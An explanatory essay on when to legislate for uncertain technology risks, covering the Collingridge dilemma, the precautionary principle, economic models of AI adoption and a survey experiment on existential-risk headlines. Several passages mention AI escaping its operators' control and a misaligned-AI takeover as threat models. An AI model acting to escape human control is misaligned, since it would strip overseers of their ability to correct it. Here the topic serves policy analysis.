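# Speed and accuracy in legislating for uncertain technology risks

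## What do speed and accuracy mean in technology law?

Technology law consists of the statutes, regulations and court decisions that govern new machines, substances and software. Much of it concerns things whose effects nobody yet understands well. A legislature that acts early has weak evidence about which harms will appear. If it waits, the evidence improves, but by then firms, workers and customers may depend on the technology and resist any change to it. Lawmakers have faced this problem with railways, nuclear power, pesticides and cloning, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). The feared harms from AI range from faked sexual images of real people, which already circulate, to catastrophes that have never happened.

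Part of the difficulty is how benefits and harms are distributed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are immediate, concrete and private, while its harms are delayed, diffuse and collective. The people who benefit tend to be organised before those who are harmed know about the harm.

People who complain that a law came too late or too soon often measure its timing in different ways, and "badly aimed" can refer to several different faults. We need to separate these meanings of speed and accuracy before asking whether lawmakers must trade one for the other.

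### Speed: four delays

The delay between the start of a harm and the law's response can have four parts: the time it takes for someone to notice the problem, for a legislature to enact a law, for the law to take effect, and for an authority to enforce it.

It can take decades to notice that a technology causes harm. Cars had long been in mass use when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to their exhaust in the 1950s. Until chemists found this mechanism, even a quick legislature could not have written a rule against it.

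Enactment can stall even when everyone is already talking about the problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that 15 years earlier he had taken part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. (That is a delay only if the country needed such a law, which is a separate question.)

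A law can take effect years after it is adopted, which is easy to overlook when judging how fast legislators acted. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the amended act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU therefore looks more than three years slower if the law is dated by when employers must comply rather than by when it was adopted.

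Enforcement is the last delay and can be the longest. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict a chemical only after proving "unreasonable risk". Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that this burden crippled the whole scheme. Thirty-five years after the act passed, basic toxicity data were still missing for most of the chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. Congress rewrote the act in 2016.

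Measuring how quickly a government responds requires deciding what counts as a response. Liu, writing about robots run by general AI models, counts a response only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also warns that a government may respond quickly to everything it can see and still be far behind, because firms report only a small share of what they deploy.

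### Accuracy: harm, coverage and remedy

A law is accurate if it targets a real harm of roughly the size lawmakers supposed, covers the products and firms that cause that harm, and provides a remedy that reduces it.

Coverage is the part that lawyers have studied most. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) uses a stock example from legal theory, a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and clean. If someone invented a silent, harmless "bubble car", the rule would ban it too, so the rule is over-inclusive. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it would miss a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flew above the park without entering it. Her real-world example is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protected people with an impairment but probably left out healthy people whose employers had learned from a genetic test that they might fall ill later. Congress passed a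 separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* classes AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "weakly defined" technologies, because each name covers many different activities with different risks. A law aimed at the name will cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Legislators who tried to ban cloning defined it so clumsily that researchers easily worked around the definitions.

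A rule can also target the right harm and the right firms and still achieve less than its drafters hoped. When cars use less fuel per mile, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Voluntary rules often fail for the simpler reason that nobody makes sure they are followed. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 "soft law" programmes for AI, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that no court directly enforces, and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

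### Two ways to be wrong

If we set aside coverage and remedy for now and consider only whether the harm is real, there are four possible cases. Lawmakers can act or not act, and the harm can turn out to be real or not.

| | The harm is real | The harm does not occur, or not at the feared scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawmakers act in time** | Protection, if coverage and remedy are right | False alarm |
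| **Lawmakers do not act, or act too late** | Missed harm | Justified restraint |

A false alarm wastes money, keeps useful products from people and reduces public trust in the next warning, while a missed harm allows the damage to happen. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), give an example of authorities making both errors at once. In the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded.

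One difficulty in using the table is that people can dispute which cell a case belongs in, even decades later. In the early 1970s biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because some experts feared that a modified organism might spread catastrophically. The biologists assessed the risk, tightened laboratory rules and resumed work, and no catastrophe followed. The episode might have been protection that worked, a false alarm or, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows, a gamble that happened to succeed.

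The other difficulty is that legislatures can amend a law once they know more. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore object to treating the decision as a single choice between acting wrongly and not acting. They also concede that amendment is rare in practice, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and so rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed. How serious each error is therefore depends on how far it can be undone, which economists study with models of irreversibility and option value (the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known).

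### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known account of why timing is hard is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He attributed this to entrenchment, in which other equipment, habits, jobs and investments grow up around the technology, along with groups that have a reason to defend it.

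Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom read on to Collingridge's proposed remedies. He advised preferring technologies and decisions with a low "control cost", which he defined as the cost of applying a remedy if a decision proves mistaken, and he did not put much faith in better forecasting. He also looked for options where people discover errors quickly and society does not rely on one design. For example, many small power stations are easier to abandon than a few enormous ones. Collingridge accepted the resulting loss of economies of scale.

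*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives good reasons to doubt that the dilemma is as severe as it sounds. A new technology often does harm in an old way. Regulators may not understand a new engine, but the chemistry of its exhaust is familiar, and most of the environmental successes of the past half-century are of this type. Control came late in many of those cases, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but it did come. The hard cases are those where the causal mechanism is new, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, or where the harm depends on how people choose to use the technology. AI probably presents risks of both old harms, such as fraud, and new ones, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control.

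A related idea, the pacing problem, is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Writers often treat the two as one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, which companies deployed widely before many of the risks became apparent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting choice as between "reckless action", meaning regulation without sufficient facts, and "paralysis".

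The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies. A legislature that could pass a statute in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know what to put in the statute. Faster procedure speeds up enactment, but only research, monitoring and reporting help a legislature notice risks.

Bennett Moses is sceptical of the metaphor of law racing to keep up with technology. Many inventions need no new law. She retells a joke by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Ordinary property and contract law would have been enough to decide it. She accepts that the metaphor is partly true, because new conduct regularly exposes gaps and ambiguities that drafters could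 not have foreseen. But the absence of a statute specific to AI does not show that a harm involving AI is lawful.

### The precautionary principle

If the evidence is bound to be incomplete, lawmakers need a rule for what to do in the meantime. The most influential candidate is the precautionary principle, which has two very different forms.

Governments endorsed the weak form of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not oblige anyone to act on a given risk, and governments can still decide that a measure is not cost-effective.

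Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". This wording comes from a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others adopted, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Sachs defines the strong principle as regulation that applies by default to any activity that poses a serious threat, even if the science is unsettled, unless the person who wants to proceed can overcome that default.

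The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He calls it paralysing because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, a strict precautionary rule would stop nuclear power, but if coal replaced it, people would die from the effects of coal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives an estimate of 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 from respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity. Sunstein still accepts that regulators should not need certainty before they act, and compares sensible precaution to buying a smoke alarm. He also cites a volume of case studies in which governments moved too slowly on real dangers, including asbestos.

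Sachs replies that American law already uses the strong principle without paralysis. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine, and a statute could likewise require a developer to prove that a product's benefits exceed its costs. He concedes that the principle should not govern every risk. That concession seems to settle much of the dispute, because Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule for all risks at once but much weaker against a legislature that imposes the burden of proof on a single activity. The legislature still has to choose the activity, though, and its false alarms can still do harm, as when a patient dies while a good drug awaits approval.

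### Tail risks and present harms

Arguments about AI law usually sort the dangers into two groups. A present harm is one already observed in people or institutions, such as misuse of personal data. A tail risk is a harm that would be extremely large if it happened, but is unlikely or of unknown likelihood. Roughly speaking, present harms often come with good evidence and tail risks with none, though there are exceptions in both groups.

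Liu's example of a poorly measured present harm is a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people still pick, pack and check them. Employment statistics show that the workers still have jobs but generally do not record changes in their pace of work, hours or control over their tasks. Pressure on wages can therefore build for some time before any official figure changes.

Nuclear power is again the opposite case. The feared event was a large release of radiation that killed many people. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but it exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The accident gave engineers and regulators a real failure to study. Experience with smaller failures improves knowledge of larger ones, but a few decades with a low death toll are not enough to show that the worst case is under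 control.

### Three views of AI legislation

There are three competing views on what this means for AI. The first is that rules against speculative catastrophes take attention, legislative time, staff and money away from addressing present harms such as privacy loss, copyright infringement and disinformation. The second is that lawmakers must act early on AI because they were too slow on social media. The third is that they should wait for evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* offers a version of this view, in which a hurried legal response is a greater threat than the technology itself because haste can make the law less durable and stop it from applying equally to everyone.

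The crowding-out view and the social media view are compatible, though they often appear on opposite sides of a debate. The first is about which harms a legislature should spend time on, and the second is about when it should act. A member of parliament who wants a quick law against faked sexual images and no law about human extinction can hold both. Waiting for evidence conflicts directly with the social media view wherever the evidence is still thin. It fits more easily with the crowding-out view, because there is usually more evidence of harms that have already begun.

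## When does it pay to legislate before the evidence is in?

The case for waiting rests on option value, an idea that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, brought into economics in 1974. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a reservoir, and in ten years it will know much better what the valley is worth as wilderness. The government can still flood the valley then, but it can never undo the flooding. It should therefore flood the valley now only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the choice. Companies face the same problem when they buy equipment they cannot resell. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, explains that a positive expected return is generally not enough to justify an investment a firm cannot undo.

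Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and sometimes that is passing a law early. A statute that is hard to repeal gives up an option, but so does allowing a harm that nobody can repair, or a technology that people will later be unable to give up. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that pupils learn less with them.

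Waiting preserves an option only if the legislature can still act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from management research that postponing a decision does not always create an option. The decision maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. The entrenchment Collingridge described can take away the right to act later.

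### When only use reveals the harm

The effect of reversibility is easiest to see in a small model. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans asks how quickly society should adopt AI if people can discover its harms only by using it. His model has two periods, and in each one a regulator decides how widely to allow the technology, from nowhere to everywhere.

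Allowing the technology everywhere produces a benefit *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*. Gans assumes that *d* is larger than *b*, so a regulator who knew about the harm would ban the technology. At the start, the regulator knows only the probability of harm, *μ*. Gains and losses in the second period count for slightly less than those today, so the regulator multiplies them by a discount factor *δ*, which is less than 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the regulator learns nothing if nobody uses it.

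Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If the regulator allows the technology everywhere, the expected payoff in the first period is *b* − *μd*. The regulator then knows the truth. With probability *μ* the technology is harmful and the regulator stops it, which yields zero. With probability 1 − *μ* it is safe and yields *b* again. The total is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

Never allowing the technology yields zero, so the regulator should allow it whenever this total is positive, which means whenever

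*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but deriving the formula from his payoff gives a plus.) In this case, either full adoption or no adoption is always at least as good as partial adoption.

Take *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. The limit is then 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow the technology only up to a 25% probability of harm, because above that it does more harm than good on average. Between 25% and 39%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to gain information. At 30%, for example, the expected loss in the first period is 0.2 and the discounted expected gain in the second is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for a net gain of 0.43.

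Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so that whatever share of the economy adopts the technology in the first period must keep it in the second. Allowing it everywhere still reveals the truth, but the truth arrives too late to be useful. Allowing it in a share *x* of the economy gives the regulator some chance of finding the harm while the rest of the economy is still free of it. If no harm appears and the outlook has improved enough, everyone else adopts in the second period. The expected payoff is

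(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of the information. It is zero when nobody uses the technology, because nobody learns, and zero again when everybody does, because nobody can act on what they learn. The best share, when it lies between none and all, is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / (2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

The draft's version of this formula also contains a slip. Full adoption is best only when *μ* ≤ *b* / ((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), which is about 15% with the same numbers. As *μ* rises above that, the regulator should allow less adoption, and above about 28.6% it should allow none. Gans puts the upper limit higher, at 32.9% with these numbers, because he does not compare partial adoption with never adopting.

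| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 20% | Everywhere | 69% of the economy |
| 25% | Everywhere | 50% of the economy |
| 30% | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| 40% | Nowhere | Nowhere |

When the probability of harm in this example is 30%, two regulators with the same evidence and stakes should make opposite decisions if one can reverse adoption and the other cannot. People could therefore agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about the law, although arguments over whether a risk is "proven enough" for legislation are usually about that probability.

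### Testing without deployment

These results depend on the assumption that nobody can find the harm without deploying the technology. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can find evidence of harm before deployment. Suppose tests catch 80% of harmful technologies, the probability of harm is still 30%, and the regulator waits one period for the results. There is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and earns 1, and a 6% chance that it is harmful, passes the tests and loses 3. The regulator bans it in the remaining 24% of cases. After discounting, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.70 × 1 − 0.06 × 3), or about 0.47.

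That is slightly better than the 0.43 from immediate adoption when adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm. The advantage disappears if the tests catch less than about 75% of harms. When adoption is irreversible, the tests are worth far more, because without them the regulator's best option is to ban the technology, which yields nothing. A temporary restriction is therefore most valuable where adoption is hard to undo and good tests exist or will exist soon. Without useful tests, a pause only delays learning from use.

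Gans thinks testing works best when laboratory conditions resemble those in the real world, as with drugs, building codes and the safety of physical products. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects on behaviour once a platform deploys it. Generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but a short test could miss the new and more personal ways to learn that it might give them over a longer period.

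A technology can be tried on a small scale outside the laboratory before its full release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article, Gans accepts that AI is likely to have consequences that are difficult to reverse, but recommends more small-scale experiments, which correspond to partial adoption in the table, instead of a pause in development. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a similar approach. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a "sandbox", a controlled setting for experiments. After the test, the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that a tax on expected harm cannot do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes.

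### When time reveals the harm

MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman reach a much more cautious conclusion than Gans. In their model, the many sectors of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

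The crucial difference from Gans is that society here learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

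*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*k* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. *μ* is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. *ρ* is the yearly discount rate, and *k* is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The terms in square brackets are the lost output of the old technology and the continuing net damage of the new one, summed over all future years.

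In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial probability of disaster and, if a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

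Two effects explain the seemingly odd result that society should be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster. First, damage grows along with capability, since a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. Second, when the growth rate is close to the discount rate, output in the distant future counts for nearly as much as output today, so a short delay loses little of the total benefit, but permanent damage becomes enormous. In the condition above, raising *g*ₙ from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks *ρ* − *g*ₙ from 1.4% to 0.2%, which multiplies the continuing damage by seven.

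With these numbers, the faster-growing technology is worth using sooner where damage would be modest, but it takes longer to become worth the risk in the most dangerous sectors. The condition implies that the safest sectors should start using it after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt more.

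The figures of 40 and 60 years depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to guide policy. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% in the same condition brings full adoption forward to about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and about 36 for the slower one, so the surprising result disappears from the example. Acemoglu and Lensman reached the 20% probability of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. They call the work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. The more robust finding is that adoption should be gradual when society learns over time and some adoption is permanent.

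Firms will usually go faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. In theory, taxing each sector by the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct the problem, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax for the whole economy slows adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. That matters when the most dangerous uses are also attractive to firms. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

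They therefore propose what they also call a regulatory sandbox, though it differs from a controlled trial. Sectors where the potential damage is below a threshold may use the technology freely, and the others may not use it until a set date. They prove that there is always a threshold and date that work better than no regulation. This gives theoretical support to laws that sort uses by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, but it does not show that any particular threshold is right. A regulator who chooses badly could still do worse than no regulation.

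### Speed limits and unproductive pauses

People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both in one model in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm controls how fast a technology scales up, knows at least as much as the regulator, and either cares too little about harm to others or gains too much if the technology succeeds. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

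Their solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants. The firm may always stay below the cap. If a firm that underweights harm slows down because of something it has learned, society generally benefits from the delay too.

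A speed limit has a practical advantage over an all-or-nothing ban, because the regulator does not have to decide at the outset whether the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because people have since learned a lot from stronger systems without significant harm. They made this judgement with hindsight, and their theorem does not depend on it.

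So far, waiting has been useful only because it produces information, but it can also give people time to make the technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University (not to be confused with Gans), studies a regulator who promises to keep the chance of catastrophe from frontier AI under a ceiling each month, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with no regulation. The limit on delay is there because a longer one might let a rival overtake. Gan shows that whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

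The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every available chip were used for safety research, and that research were as productive as the scenario implies, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, well within the 30-month deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that, the task takes longer than 30 months and no rule can meet both the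 ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also finds a policy that does keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the scenario's value. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it needs a much smaller share of its chips to keep to that path and can use the rest for more safety research. At the minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

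Laws that slow development can increase the risk of catastrophe. A dangerous system adds risk every month it runs, and a slower developer spends more months at each dangerous stage. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, permanently restricting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more computing power and passes through the later stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. The benefit of the early pause also depends on the assumption that faster progress does not make each new step more dangerous.

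The scenario also illustrates how late the evidence might come. Three quarters of the danger on the unregulated path falls in the last three months, so a legislature that waited for obvious signs of danger would have almost no time to respond. Gan based that timing on a curve he chose, along which danger rises steeply with capability, rather than on data, and he describes all the scenario's magnitudes as judgements. He notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower, and that one group gives a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century. His 57% and 69% limits stay the same under lower estimates only because he lowers the ceiling too.

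### Why the models point in different directions

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that a regulator should be careful with irreversible adoption. They disagree mainly about whether people have to use a technology to learn about its harms. If they do, a delay postpones the evidence as well as the harm. Otherwise, society loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. This is a factual question, and the answer differs from harm to harm, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all of "AI".

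Gans's argument fits present harms best. He says much of the recent push for regulation concerns job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which resemble problems from earlier waves of information technology. People can notice many of these harms in use and respond with retraining, better security or restrictions on particular products. The same reasoning fails for a catastrophe that ends human control. The regulator in his model suffers the damage for one period, learns from it and then stops. If the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, it may be too late to stop. Smaller incidents might give warning, and developers can test for dangerous abilities before release, so the case for early rules on tail risks depends heavily on how informative those incidents and tests are.

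The size of the possible damage also matters, and it is often as uncertain as the probability of harm. If the damage *d* in Gans's model is 100 instead of 4, the highest acceptable probability of harm falls from 39% to 1.9% when adoption is reversible, and from 15% to 0.5% for full adoption when it is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

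The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2009. If the probability of a loss falls slowly enough as the loss gets larger (a "fat tail"), extreme outcomes can dominate the expected loss even if each one is very unlikely. This is a serious reason not to ignore tail risks, but it is less helpful for deciding which ones to regulate, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the outcomes with the least evidence.

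### Politics, competing harms and badly written rules

Gans's regulator commits to a rule in advance, but the other models have a single regulator who can respond as soon as the evidence changes. Real legislatures amend their rules much less readily. In Gans's earlier example with reversible adoption and a 30% probability of harm, a temporary ban with good tests was worth 0.47 and immediate adoption was worth 0.43. Immediate adoption becomes the better choice if the chance that the legislature will fail to lift the ban after good test results is more than about 8%.

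The same applies to promises to remove a technology later. If industry might block a ban, or users might become too dependent to comply, adoption is less reversible than it looked. In the example, allowing the technology everywhere is worse than never allowing it once the chance of being stuck with a harmful technology exceeds about 53%. Anyone who uses option value to argue about legislation therefore has to estimate both the political chance of repealing a mistaken law and that of restricting an established technology. Sunset clauses and trigger rules are meant to raise those chances.

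The models also deal with one technology and one decision at a time. None of the calculations above accounts for crowding out work on present harms, so they can show that a law against a tail risk is worth having, but not that it should take priority over that work. They also leave out harms that the technology might prevent, such as deaths from a disease that AI helps to cure, unless these are counted in the general benefit.

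Finally, the regulator in these models can control adoption exactly, with no loopholes and no harmless products banned by mistake. In Gans's irreversible case at 30%, allowing the technology everywhere would produce benefits of 1.9 over the two periods and expected damage of 2.28, so a perfect ban is better by 0.38. But if a ban eliminated all the benefits and more than a sixth of the damage still occurred, perhaps because criminals ignored the law or firms moved abroad, the ban would be worse than no law. None of these economists uses measured error rates of real regulators, and with margins this narrow, such errors could easily reverse the result.

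## Does talk of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. Extinction, or a decline from which humanity could never recover, is called an existential risk, and it is the largest tail risk in the debate over AI law. Critics soon replied that such warnings do harm by drawing concern away from the ways AI is already hurting people.

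### The argument and its holders

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes these remarks in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) in order to rebut them.

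Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published online in August 2023. The existing harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". When AI executives met President Biden that summer, their companies made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. Much of their case depends on the claim that language models cannot reason and that a machine going rogue is therefore a fantasy.

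The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee adopted a milder version of this argument in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), after hearing 41 expert witnesses. It concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years, and very probably not within ten, and that they "must not distract" policymakers from more immediate priorities. The committee treated catastrophes that kill more than 1,000 people in the UK separately from existential risks, and still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. It worried that the government was neglecting commercial opportunities as well as present harms.

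The argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms was still being made in 2026, when company executives were giving much stronger warnings. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes seven moves that technology companies use to avoid regulation. Under "distract", they support ethics centres and work on model safety, usually as an alternative to legislation, which occupies talented people who might otherwise design enforceable rules. Under "amplify", they issue vague statements about existential risk every few years. These statements fill the media and divert journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and abuses of copyright.

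Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" meant to hide their reluctance to regulate themselves and to forestall government oversight. He wrote four days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Unlike Hanna and Bender, who treated the danger as imaginary in Scientific American, Barrett accepts that lawmakers may one day need a way to shut AI systems down, so his version of the argument does not require catastrophe to be impossible.

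People who argue that talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms make three different causal claims. One is that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or fraud. Another is that newspapers and politicians have limited space and time, so covering superintelligence leaves less of both for privacy, even if people remain just as worried about it. The third is that companies talk about distant risks deliberately, to keep regulators away from the products they sell now. Researchers can test the claim about worry in an experiment, but the other two need other evidence, and either could be true even if the claim about worry is false.

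### What headlines do to worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose one afterwards to fit the data.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines each, with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

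In Study 1, on 1 February 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2, on 21 May, they split it into two questions, asking 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, on 13 June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

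The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested (they registered 69 across the three studies).

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
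| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

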